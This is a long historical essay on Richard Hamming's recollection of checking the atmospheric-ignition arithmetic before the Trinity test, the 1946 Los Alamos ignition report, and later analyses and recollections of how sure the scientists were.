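# Richard Hamming's recollection of the atmospheric ignition calculation

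## Hamming's account: correct arithmetic, unmeasured physics

Atmospheric ignition is a self-sustaining nuclear fusion reaction that spreads through the air from an explosion. While American physicists were designing the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, some of them worried that it might start such a reaction, but their calculations indicated that it would not. The mathematician Richard Hamming (1915–1998) recalled late in life that a physicist asked him to check the arithmetic in one of these calculations shortly before Trinity, the first test of the bomb, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct, but he noticed that the calculation depended on quantities nobody had measured. Writers on the risks of advanced AI now use the story to discuss the doubt that remains after a calculation indicates that something is safe.

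Hamming is best known for the error-correcting codes named after him, which let a machine find and repair a mistake in its own data. He developed them at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1940s. Before that, in April 1945, he had joined Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that developed the atomic bomb, to run the IBM calculating machines in the division headed by the physicist Hans Bethe. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, a book based on his lectures at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, Hamming (1997) called himself "sort of a janitor of computing" there. He kept the machines running so that the physicists could work on physics. One of the main machines, the IBM 601, used punched cards and did perhaps one multiplication every two or three seconds.

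The laboratory needed so much machine computation because it could not test a small-scale atomic bomb. The explosion comes from a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others. Below a certain amount of material, the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies away. As Hamming put it, "either you have a critical mass or you do not". The laboratory therefore compared designs by calculation until it had one to test in the desert.

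### Ignition and cross sections

Air is about four-fifths nitrogen and one-fifth oxygen. The nuclei of both are positively charged, so they repel each other. Two nitrogen nuclei, with seven protons each, repel each other with 49 times the force between two single protons at the same distance. At ordinary temperatures, the nuclei never come close enough to react. A nuclear explosion heats the air next to it enough that a few of the fastest nuclei might overcome the repulsion, collide and rearrange into different nuclei, releasing energy.

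The reactions alone would be harmless, but the energy they release heats the surrounding air, which makes more nuclei fast enough to react. Meanwhile, the hot air loses energy, chiefly by radiation and expansion. Ignition therefore depends on whether the reactions supply energy faster than the air loses it. If they do, the burning region grows. If the losses are larger, it cools and goes out.

To work out the supply, a physicist needs a cross section, a measure of how likely two particles are to react when they meet. Physicists usually picture each nucleus as a small disc facing an oncoming particle, with a reaction occurring whenever the particle hits the disc. The cross section is the disc's area, stated in barns. One barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the actual area of a large nucleus seen face-on. But the disc is only an aid to calculation. Its area changes with the speed of the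 collision, and for nuclei that repel each other it shrinks to almost nothing at low speeds.

In a gas with *n* identical nuclei per cubic centimetre, the heating per cubic centimetre per second is

½ *n*² × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × *Q*

where σ is the cross section, *v* the relative speed of two nuclei, *Q* the energy that each reaction releases, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds present in the gas. The factor of one half prevents each pair from counting twice. Most of this was within reach in 1945. The density of air gives *n*, the masses of the nuclei before and after the reaction give *Q*, and the temperature gives the spread of speeds. The cross section was the gap. In principle a laboratory can measure it without any bomb, by firing a beam of nitrogen nuclei at a nitrogen target and counting the reactions. In practice the beam has to reach the energies that matter, and in 1945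 no such measurements existed. Whoever did the calculation had to take σ from theory or from a guess, and a value ten times too small would make the heating ten times too small as well.

### The request

Hamming told the story in "Mathematics on a Distant Planet", an article in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Shortly before the test, a man came to him with some arithmetic to check. Hamming agreed, intending to hand the job to a subordinate, and asked what it was. The man said it was the probability that the test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere, and Hamming decided to check it himself.

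The man came back for the answer the next day. Hamming told him that the arithmetic was apparently correct, but that he did not know whether the formulas for the cross sections of oxygen and nitrogen were right, since there could have been no experiments at the energies needed. The man replied, in what Hamming remembered as the manner of a physicist talking to a mathematician, that Hamming was there to check the arithmetic and not the physics, and then left.

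Hamming was now unhappy because he had helped to put all known life at risk without understanding an essential part of the reasoning. He was pacing the corridor when a friend asked what was wrong. Hamming explained, and the friend said, "Never mind, Hamming, no one will ever blame you."

The joke is accurate, because if the calculation had been wrong, nobody would have been left to blame anyone. Engineers are careful about bridges because they fear having to answer for a mistake, but that fear doesn't apply to a mistake nobody would survive.

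The physicist's reply is easier to defend than it sounds. Hamming had no special knowledge of nuclear reactions, and he insisted in his book that only an expert in the field can know whether something left out of a simulation is vital or safe to ignore. By that principle, the physicist was right to leave the physics to physicists. Hamming could only confirm that the numbers followed from the formulas.

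But he also came to distrust this division of labour, and a Navy interception problem he programmed some years after the war shows why. It had 28 simultaneous differential equations, and he refused to run it until the friend who had posed it went through the code with him step by step. They found that Hamming had limited certain values to a maximum of 1 at the end of the calculation, as one would for a voltage. The friend saw that the limit applied to the movement of a fin, so it had to enter at every step. Each man had been sure what the symbols meant, but they had interpreted them differently. Hamming doubted that live trials with aircraft would ever have exposed the mistake. A check of the arithmetic would also have missed it, because the arithmetic was correct.

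### How good the evidence is

The first twenty-one chapters of *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* do not mention atmospheric ignition, although retellings often link the story to the book. These chapters include the three on simulation, where Hamming describes the bomb computations at length. The index has no entry for ignition either. The closest passage is about the chemistry of the upper atmosphere just after an atomic explosion, a problem that chemists at Bell Laboratories were considering taking on for the government. It concerns ordinary chemical reactions, with about a hundred differential equations in each case, and mentions no danger to the planet.

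The source is the *Monthly* article of August–September 1998. Davis (1998), in *Richard Hamming*, traces it to a luncheon talk Hamming gave to the Northern California Section of the Mathematical Association of America in San Francisco on 22 February 1997. Hamming died in January 1998, before the article was published.

This is one man's memory, told at the age of 82, more than fifty-one years after the event. Hamming named neither the physicist nor the friend. He had also been telling students versions of his Los Alamos recollections for years, and the line about critical mass appears twice in the book and again in the talk. A story told that often stays consistent, but the retelling may have changed it.

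Two details in Hamming's account seem slightly inaccurate. He remembered the calculation as giving a probability, whereas the surviving Los Alamos report on the question, written in 1946, compares the rates at which hot air gains and loses energy. He also spoke of "capture" cross sections, a term physicists mostly use for a nucleus absorbing a neutron, though the main concern was nitrogen nuclei reacting with one another. Either could be loose wording for a lunchtime audience. He may also have checked a different calculation, now lost, since the 1946 report was written after Trinity. And he had half a century to read about the subject, so his objection may have become sharper than it was at the time.

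Hamming would have accepted much of this. In the opening chapter of his book, he complained that no two reports he had found of wartime Los Alamos seemed to agree. Elsewhere he warned readers about accounts like his own of how he discovered his codes, because a person can report only the conscious part of what happened.

Still, the story is consistent with the other evidence. Hamming ran the computing, so it would have been natural for a colleague to ask him to check the arithmetic. The dialogue rests on his word, but the scientific part does not depend on his memory, because the 1946 report also lacked measured cross sections for nitrogen and used assumed values. How anxious the other scientists felt about this gap is a separate question, and several of them left their own recollections of it.

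### Simulations and the things they stand for

Hamming spent much of his later career on computer simulation, and he asked his students why anyone should believe that a simulation is relevant. He had found that people tended to answer by describing the size of the computer.

Hamming's best example came from a dinner in Pasadena, where he sat next to the man responsible for estimating the reliability of early space flights. The man said they never launched without a reliability above 99 point something percent, which Hamming illustrated with "say 99.44%". There had been about eight space shots by then. One had clearly failed, and a rehearsal on the ground had killed its astronauts. If each flight had a 99.44% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure in eight would be about 4%, and the chance of two or more would be below one in a thousand. Hamming and the diner on the man's other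 side pressed him until he admitted that the number was the reliability of the simulation, not of the flight. He said everyone understood that, but he didn't answer when Hamming asked whether "everyone" included the director who approved the launches.

The same confusion could arise in the ignition case. Correct arithmetic supports a conclusion about the atmosphere only if the formulas and the numbers fed into them are also right. A busy director told that the arithmetic was correct could easily take this to mean that the conclusion was correct too. Nothing in Hamming's account suggests that anybody at Los Alamos made this mistake, and the physicist who sent him back to the arithmetic plainly knew the difference.

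Hamming distrusted measurements too. In a chapter called "Unreliable Data", he wrote that new measurements of a quantity usually fall outside the confidence limits set by earlier experimenters. Confidence limits are the range within which the true value should lie with some stated probability, so if they were accurate, this would seldom happen. In his experience, scientists know their numbers less well than they think. In 1945, there were no measurements at all for collisions between nitrogen nuclei.

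### Why bad data did no harm to the bomb

Hamming himself raises the serious objection that the bomb calculations also used poor data, yet gave excellent predictions.

The calculations modelled an implosion, in which ordinary explosives crush a sphere of nuclear material inwards. The physicists divided the sphere into thin concentric shells and time into steps of a hundred-millionth of a second. At each step the machines worked out the forces on every shell and moved it accordingly. This required the equation of state, the curve that relates the pressure in a material to its density, which hardly anyone knew at such high pressures. Hamming described a very large sheet of graph paper with a few scattered points on it, some from high-pressure laboratories and others inferred from earthquakes, the density of the cores of stars, and the theory of infinite pressure. Someone drew a line through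 them with a draughtsman's curve. The staff read the line to three decimal places, guessed whether the fourth was a 0 or a 5, and filled in values between the readings to make a table of five and sometimes six digits, which became the official data.

After the war Hamming stayed on for six months, partly to find out how this could possibly have worked. His answer has two parts. What moves a shell is the difference between the pressures on its two sides, and he found that the computation was in effect using second differences of the curve, expressions of the form

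*f*(*x* + *h*) − 2*f*(*x*) + *f*(*x* − *h*)

Errors in the curve's overall height or tilt cancel in such an expression, so only errors in its curvature matter. As the bomb went off, each shell travelled up the curve and at least partly down again, which roughly averaged out local errors in the curvature.

He compared this to the feedback amplifier of the Bell engineer H. S. Black. If an amplifier has gain *A* and feeds a fraction β of its output back to oppose the input signal, its overall gain is *A*/(1 + *A*β). When *A*β is large, this is almost exactly 1/β, so the value of *A* hardly matters. An engineer can therefore build a precise instrument from imprecise parts, provided that the one component that sets β is good. Hamming advised following each doubtful number through the whole computation to see whether something compensates for its errors or whether it has "no feedback protection".

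An unknown cross section has little of this protection. It multiplies the result instead of entering the heating formula through a difference, so an error in its overall size does not cancel. Averaging helps somewhat, because ⟨σ*v*⟩ covers many collision speeds and would smooth out a bump or dip at any one of them. But a wrong theoretical formula is likely to be wrong in the same direction over a wide range of speeds, so the average would be wrong in that direction too.

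In the air, heat speeds up the reactions, which produce more heat. This is positive feedback, the opposite of the feedback in Black's amplifier. Energy losses also rise with temperature and counteract this heating. The calculation has to determine which effect is larger, so one cannot assume the answer to excuse uncertain data.

Hamming did not point out another difference between the bomb predictions and the ignition calculation. He knew the bomb predictions were accurate because people compared them with the results after the bomb went off, and he explained why the bad data had been harmless only after he knew that it had been. The ignition calculation was supposed to show that Trinity was safe to carry out, but Trinity was also the first real check on the calculation.

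The physicist with the sheet of arithmetic was not necessarily reckless. An unmeasured number is dangerous only if some plausible value would change the conclusion. If hot air loses energy a thousand times faster than the reactions supply it, for example, the cross section could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the fire would still go out. Hamming doesn't say how wide the margin was, and he may never have known. The 1946 report addresses the margin by using worst-case values, chosen to exaggerate the danger, wherever the true cross sections were unknown.

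## The case that ignition was ruled out: the 1946 report

In August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller finished a secret Los Alamos report called *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The government declassified it in 1979. Konopinski and Teller were theoretical physicists, and Teller had raised the question of whether a bomb could ignite the air in 1942. The three had no measured cross section for a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei, the same gap that had bothered Hamming, so they assumed that nitrogen reacts more readily than they had reason to believe and calculated whether the air would burn under that assumption.

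They calculated a safety factor, the rate at which heated air loses energy divided by the rate at which nuclear reactions supply it. Above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that the factor stays above 1 at every temperature but falls quickly as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 beyond 10 MeV. A temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, more than seven thousand times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. The physicist Ani Aprahamian quotes the passage in which they called the safety factor's fall "disquieting" in the lecture slides *Nuclear Astrophysics 1*.

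### What the reactions could supply

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less tightly bound than those of oxygen, so rearranging them releases more energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The most energetic of the likely reactions produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV. Complete fusion into silicon would release more, but it is rare, and the extra energy leaves as gamma rays that do not heat the air. The three assumed that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV.

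For the cross section they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, as though any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. One version of the calculation used 2 barns at all energies, ignoring the electrical repulsion between the nuclei. The other used 2 barns only for collisions above about 8.5 MeV, the energy needed to overcome the repulsion. Below that energy, the nuclei can still react by quantum tunnelling, and George Gamow had worked out in 1928 how steeply the chance of this drops as the energy falls.

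With these inputs, and about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei in each cubic centimetre of air, the heating for each nitrogen nucleus is

½ × (4 × 10¹⁹) × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × 17.7 MeV

per second. If σ stays at 2 barns, this comes to about 0.42 √*T* MeV per microsecond, where *T* is the temperature in MeV. At 10 MeV, each nucleus would gain roughly 1.3 MeV every microsecond.

The products of one reaction might also react with fresh nitrogen, and for this there were some measurements. Physicists had fired neutrons at nitrogen, and even at its peaks the cross section was only about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of what the three men had assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen. They also considered hydrogen, since intense heating over the sea could raise clouds of steam, and judged that it would not increase the danger beyond what the nitrogen figures already implied.

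### What the hot air loses

An electron that passes close to a nucleus swerves, and a swerving charge gives off X-rays. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Ordinary air blocks most X-rays, but at these temperatures the atoms have lost their electrons and the air is nearly transparent, so the energy escapes.

The nuclei are hotter than the electrons, though. A fast nucleus shares its energy readily with other nuclei, which are about as heavy, but only slowly with the much lighter electrons. The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it, which is only around half an MeV when the nuclei are at 10 MeV. This gap makes the air easier to ignite, because cooler electrons radiate less. A calculation that assumed a single temperature would have greatly overstated the safety factor.

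The safety factor falls so fast because the nuclei repel each other. In a gas at temperature *T*, the share of encounters with enough energy to clear a barrier *B* is (1 + *B*/*T*)e^(−*B*/*T*), which is tiny when *T* is well below *B*. The table gives this share for a barrier of 8.5 MeV. The safety factors in the first three rows are rough values from textbook formulas for the radiation and the heat transfer, with tunnelling included; the last comes from the 1946 report.

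| Temperature of the nuclei | Encounters that clear the barrier | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV | 0.2% | a few hundred |
| 2 MeV | 7% | about 10 |
| 5 MeV | 49% | about 3 |
| just beyond 10 MeV | about 80% | 1.6 |

Once most encounters clear the barrier, further heating has little left to unlock, and the supply levels off.

The argument so far assumes that the radiation escapes. A very large fire might trap it, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller explained in their introduction that this would not sustain the fire, because filling even a small space with hot radiation takes far more energy than the reactions could provide. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air reacted and none of the energy escaped, the volume would reach only about 16 million degrees, whatever the reaction cross section. That is roughly the temperature at the centre of the Sun, where nitrogen nuclei do not fuse with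 one another.

A ball of hot air tens of metres wide falls between a small fire, which leaks radiation, and a huge one, which fills with it. An X-ray crossing the ball has a fair chance of hitting an electron on the way out. The electron usually has more energy, so the X-ray gains energy from the collision and carries it off. This inverse Compton effect cools the electrons further, and it gets stronger as the ball grows because the X-rays have further to travel. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left it out of the figure of 1.6 and treated it as an extra margin. They estimated that it would stop a spreading reaction within a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

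### Heating 57 metres of air

A safety factor of 1.6 is small, but it matters only if something can heat the air to 10 MeV. The heated region must also be large enough for the alpha particles to give up their energy inside it rather than in the cold air outside. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the necessary radius at 57 metres.

A sphere of that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV the average nucleus has 15 MeV of kinetic energy, so the nuclei need 6 × 10³² MeV. The electrons are cooler, at roughly 1 MeV each, and bring the total to about 9 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases around 5 × 10²⁶ MeV when it fissions completely, so supplying that energy would take nearly two million kilograms.

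The Trinity bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) gives its yield as 20 kilotons of TNT, which corresponds to the fission of about one kilogram. Even if all that energy had heated that sphere evenly, it would have fallen short by a factor of more than a million. By the 1946 estimate, at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the sphere, because the rest leaves the bomb as radiation. The shortfall is then a factor of more than a hundred million, and the fissile material needed would fill several thousand cubic metres. The report's summary, quoted in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, mentions bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

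The argument hardly depends on the 1.6 for Trinity, but it depends on it more for the hydrogen bomb, which Teller was already keen to build. He and his colleagues noted that a bomb burning deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of equal energy, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. They also considered reactions that leave oxygen and carbon instead of magnesium and an alpha particle. Those heavier fragments stop sooner, so a sphere of only 7 metres would be enough. It has about one five-hundredth of the volume, and heating it to 10 MeV would take about 64 megatons. The Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, the largest bomb ever exploded, released about 50 megatons.

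That is close, but the comparison assumes that all of the bomb's energy goes into the motion of particles in a ball of air 14 metres across, which no real bomb comes near. The reaction that produces oxygen and carbon also releases only about 10.5 MeV. If every collision went that way, the safety factor at 10 MeV would be about 2.7 instead of 1.6. Still, for the largest hydrogen bombs, the case against ignition has to rest mainly on the energy balance, and much less on the difficulty of starting the reaction.

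### Hamming's doubt and the three authors' answer

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller shared Hamming's doubt about the data. They wrote that the nitrogen cross section was not known from observation, and they ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking. Hamming had therefore seen the real weakness in the data, whether or not the sheet he checked resembled their report.

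The 1946 report concludes that the air would not burn even at a reaction cross section of 2 barns, which it treats as higher than the true value. Hamming's visitor did not tell him this, or Hamming did not remember it. Hamming also mentioned oxygen, which the report deals with in a sentence because oxygen nuclei are so stable that their reactions release comparatively little energy.

The report's safety factor of 1.6 means that the losses exceed the gains by 60% if the physics is right. Converting that into a probability like the one Hamming remembered would require estimating how likely the physics is to be wrong by that much, and nobody at Los Alamos seems to have tried.

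The safety factor of only 1.6 also makes Hamming's job look more important than he thought it was. A twofold error in the arithmetic would reverse the answer, whereas it would do no harm if the safety factor were in the hundreds.

### How far the exaggeration reaches

The geometric size of the nuclei was a reasonable ceiling to assume for the cross section, but a cross section can exceed it. Los Alamos had a counterexample in the reaction between deuterium and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) reports that physicists measured a cross section for this reaction about a hundred times that of deuterium with itself. The modern peak value is 5 barns, several times the geometric size of the two nuclei, so using that size as a worst case would have badly underestimated the cross section.

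Physicists in 1946 understood why nitrogen is different. Particles behave as waves, and at certain energies a pair of nuclei can resonate and react as though they were as large as their wavelength. For deuterium and tritium at the resonance peak, the wavelength is about twenty times the distance at which the nuclei touch. For two nitrogen nuclei meeting at 10 MeV, it is less than half the distance at which they touch, because they are heavier and have far more energy. A resonance in a head-on collision could add one or two hundredths of a barn. So 2 barns was a fair ceiling for nitrogen, but seeing why requires some quantum mechanics, which a mathematician checking the sums could not have been expected to know.

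The exaggeration applies mostly to the supply of energy. For the loss of energy, the three men relied on the theory of bremsstrahlung and on their account of how electrons take heat from nuclei. If hot electrons radiated 40% less than the three men calculated, the safety factor just beyond 10 MeV would drop slightly below 1 on their assumptions. The air would still be safe if the true cross section were well below 2 barns, but in 1946 nobody had measured how far below it was. The ratio also leaves out the inverse Compton effect and the expansion of the hot air, which both add to the margin of safety. At 10 MeV, a typical nucleus would cross the 57 metres in about four microseconds. In that time even the exaggerated reactions would supply only a third of the energy it already had, so the ball would be flying apart before the fire could establish itself.

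An error in the picture of how the fire burns is harder to guard against, because doubling a cross section to be safe does not account for a process that nobody has thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated the burning region as a ball, and later as a flat front moving through the air. They admitted a "distant probability" that some less simple mode of burning could keep itself going. They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still be catastrophic for the world because of the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination.

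The conclusion for Trinity rests on two arguments, and both would have to fail for it to be wrong. The air loses energy faster than it gains it, and the bomb was millions of times too weak to heat enough air. A mistake about bremsstrahlung could undermine the first argument, but it would not make the bomb any stronger. An unknown mode of burning might get around both arguments, but it would have to work at temperatures thousands of times lower than those in the report, where nitrogen nuclei almost never get close enough to react.

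The report that Teller and Konopinski signed in 1946 concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to propagate. Teller was more confident in his later account, Time's *The Work of Many Men*, which credits Konopinski with having proved during the war that such a reaction could not spread "under any circumstances".

### Later checks

The measurements that Hamming found lacking were made within a decade. In the early 1950s, as the United States prepared to test hydrogen bombs about a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity device, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist on the project, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured cross section was smaller than the geometric one.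 Switkowski and colleagues measured it again in 1976, and it probably never reaches 1 barn. Halving the assumed cross section doubles the safety factor, so the minimum rises from 1.6 to at least 3.2.

The tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The essay *(Don't fear) the strangelet* points out that more than two thousand nuclear explosions since Trinity have failed to ignite the air. This shows that the kinds of bombs people have built don't ignite it. But those bombs heated the surrounding air to millions of degrees, and the 1.6 applies at more than a hundred billion degrees, so none of them came close to testing that figure.

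Wiescher and Langanke also mention that the 1946 analysis missed a reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction does not change the conclusion about ignition, because it uses up a neutron, releases little energy and produces no new neutron to continue the chain. Still, very able people missed it while looking for dangerous reactions between bombs and nitrogen. Wiescher told Advanced Science News, in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), that scientists in the early test programme did not know how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models were "pretty good".

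The most thorough check of the theory dates from 1979. H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, had warned of atmospheric ignition four years earlier and wanted someone to redo the calculation on a modern computer. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, published an analysis in *Physical Review A* that went beyond repeating the calculation. Wood was a protégé of Teller, so he was hardly an outsider, but publishing in an open journal allowed anyone to challenge the argument.

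Weaver and Wood worked out the conditions that any self-sustaining nuclear burn must meet to travel arbitrarily far through a layer of gas or liquid. They separately analyzed burns in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter and burns in which the matter is much hotter, which covers both the burns that trap radiation and those that leak it in the 1946 report. Their conditions apply to every burn within the model, including modes nobody has described, so they address much of the worry about less simple modes of burning. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain such a burn. To find a case that would work, they had to assume an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium and a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite it.

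## How sure the scientists were before Trinity

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller dated their report 14 August 1946, but some popular articles place it about six months before Trinity. The earlier date would make it the obvious candidate for the calculation Hamming checked. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the opposite mistake when he wrote that physicists showed ignition to be impossible only after the test. They had studied the question since 1942. Few of their wartime papers on it are known, so most of the evidence about how sure they were comes from what they said later.

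### From Berkeley to Los Alamos

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. They quickly agreed that it was, and Teller steered them towards a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make deuterium burn. One day Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air react. Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan. In the transcript, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says he sat down with the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

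Robert Serber, who was working on bomb theory with Oppenheimer, remembered it the same way. Serber (1992) called it "a question only for a few hours" in *The Los Alamos Primer*. He also recalled that Bethe came up with the inverse Compton effect that summer to show that Teller's hydrogen bomb would lose its heat too fast. Four years later, Teller and his co-authors counted the same effect as an extra margin of safety against igniting the atmosphere.

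Meanwhile, Oppenheimer had taken the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who directed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Serber remembered a telephone call, while Wiescher and Langanke describe a train journey to Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan. Both may be right, since Philip Ball wrote in Nautilus that Oppenheimer telephoned first to say he was coming. Ball's date of July 1943 seems to be a year late. By Bethe's account, Oppenheimer accepted the rebuttal when he got back. Serber complained that Compton didn't have the sense to keep quiet, and that the idea "somehow got into a document that went to Washington". Every so often someone noticed it there and sent the question back to the physicists.

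In a filmed interview for the Web of Stories archive, Teller said that Compton used the danger as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory. Once Los Alamos opened in 1943, Konopinski studied ignition there with Teller's small group. Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" from this work. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but it is known mainly from references to it.

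The best surviving description of the early calculation is in the official technical history of Los Alamos, which the philosopher David Hawkins wrote in 1947. In a passage Ball quotes in Nautilus, Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" ruled ignition out. The physicists had assumed the most energetic reaction and the largest cross section that theory allowed. In their calculation, energy losses at a temperature of 3 MeV exceeded the energy supply by a factor of 60.

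The formulas behind the 1946 report give only about 6 at that temperature, so the early calculation was probably not just a draft of the later one. The physicists who did it may have assumed that the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, which would greatly overstate the losses. If so, the physicists at Trinity thought the margin was wider than it was. The difference hardly mattered for that bomb, which could not heat the air to anywhere near 3 MeV.

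### Why Bethe was certain

Bethe published his reasons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* eight months after Trinity and five months before the secret report. Bethe (1946) explained that a bomb contains far more inert material than nuclear explosive, so the air around it reaches only about a million degrees. He put the centre of an ordinary star at 20 million degrees. Even there, the reactions of protons with carbon take millions of years to use up the carbon, which makes them at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion.

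Bethe also had an answer to Hamming's objection that nobody could have done experiments at the energies needed. He agreed that physicists should be cautious above the energies they had studied, where new phenomena might appear, but the energies in heated air were lower than those in ordinary laboratory experiments. Experiments on light nuclei at low energies had always confirmed Gamow's theory of tunnelling. The greatest danger was an unknown resonance. Bethe wrote that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak, and he judged existing bombs "safe by enormous margins".

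His article does not discuss reactions between two nitrogen nuclei, the case Teller had raised. The argument is even stronger for that case because the nuclei repel each other more. According to Gamow's formula, the chance that two colliding nitrogen nuclei react at a million degrees is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. A cross section wrong by a factor of a million would make no practical difference.

Bethe could therefore be certain about Trinity without any measurement of how nitrogen nuclei react with each other. He told Horgan that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible", and that he himself never thought of it at the test. He was worried about the initiator, which supplied the first neutrons, because he had helped design it.

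In 1946 he acknowledged that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test, and that some scientists might see "a remote chance of our concepts of theoretical physics being false". He did not count himself among them, and he thought nuclear war was a far greater danger.

### Compton's three in a million

Compton had less reason to be sure. According to Bethe, Compton saw neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. Yet he was one of the people who had to decide whether the work should continue. CounterPunch (2025), citing a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that Compton recalled deciding that the bombs "must never be made" unless the physicists could show reliably that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans would ignite. He considered even a Nazi victory better than a chance of ending humanity. That is a reasonable position for someone who has to rely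 on other people's mathematics, because ignition would have killed everyone that winning the war was meant to protect.

The famous figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in 1959. In the passage that Inside Science reproduces, Compton would stop the project if the chances of vaporizing the earth were "more than approximately three in one million". Three in a million was therefore the most risk he would accept. Buck did not give the calculated risk, writing only that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Retellings often confuse Compton's limit with the calculated risk, and Horgan's addendum to the Bethe interview changes the figure to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

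There are good reasons to doubt the story. It would be quite a coincidence for the risk to come out just below a limit chosen in advance. Neither Hawkins's history nor the 1946 report gives a probability. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Ball noticed that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wondered how much of the interview took place.

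Teller, though, used a similar figure when he told Web of Stories that measurements and calculations after the war had improved "our assurance of one in a million" to something like one in many trillions. He may only have meant that the chance was tiny, and Buck's number, which had been in print for at least twenty years by then, may have influenced his. Still, Teller knew the wartime calculations well, and he described them as leaving a small chance of error.

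### The exchange between Dudley and Bethe

In November 1975, Dudley revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin*. He treated three in a million as the risk the physicists had calculated. He argued that the danger had been real and that nuclear weapons might still set off a runaway reaction. Bethe replied in 1976 that no such probability had ever existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

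The US government asked the Livermore laboratory for its opinion, and its director sent a scathing reply. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes new computer calculations in which nitrogen nuclei reacted five times as readily as their geometric size would suggest. With a cross section that large, the safety factor in the 1946 report would have fallen below 1 at the highest temperatures. The simulated bomb released 375 megatons in a fraction of a microsecond, but the air cooled so quickly that the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

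Batzel's reference list also dates the 1946 report's declassification to February 1973, so the usual date of 1979 must be wrong. Dudley could have read the report before he wrote.

Dudley accepted some of the criticism but suggested that ordinary hydrogen in the oceans might react. The editor of the *Bulletin* pointed out that this would take conditions like those inside the Sun. He then ended the correspondence, joking that another reply from Bethe might set off a chain reaction that the magazine could not contain.

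Bethe was right about the physics, but his remark about probabilities doesn't settle how sure people should have been in 1945. Although the air either can burn or can't, how far to trust a calculation before the first test is a matter of probability. Compton could reasonably have been less sure of the calculation than the man who had done it.

### Fermi's bet, Conant's fright and Teller's letter

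Shortly before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. Bethe said Fermi did not believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the bomb project, was displeased. The bets are not evidence of how likely ignition was, because no one could have collected on a bet that the world would end.

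Matheny also mentioned an account in which Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10%. The figure seems to come from a quip that ignition would be a miracle, and that a miracle had about a 10% chance. If Fermi had meant it, he would surely have tried to stop the test, and nothing in these recollections suggests that he did.

James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, was frightened for a moment. He had expected a quick flash, but the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. His first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility he remembered people had "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". Because the joke was so recent, his reaction is weak evidence of how likely he had thought ignition was beforehand.

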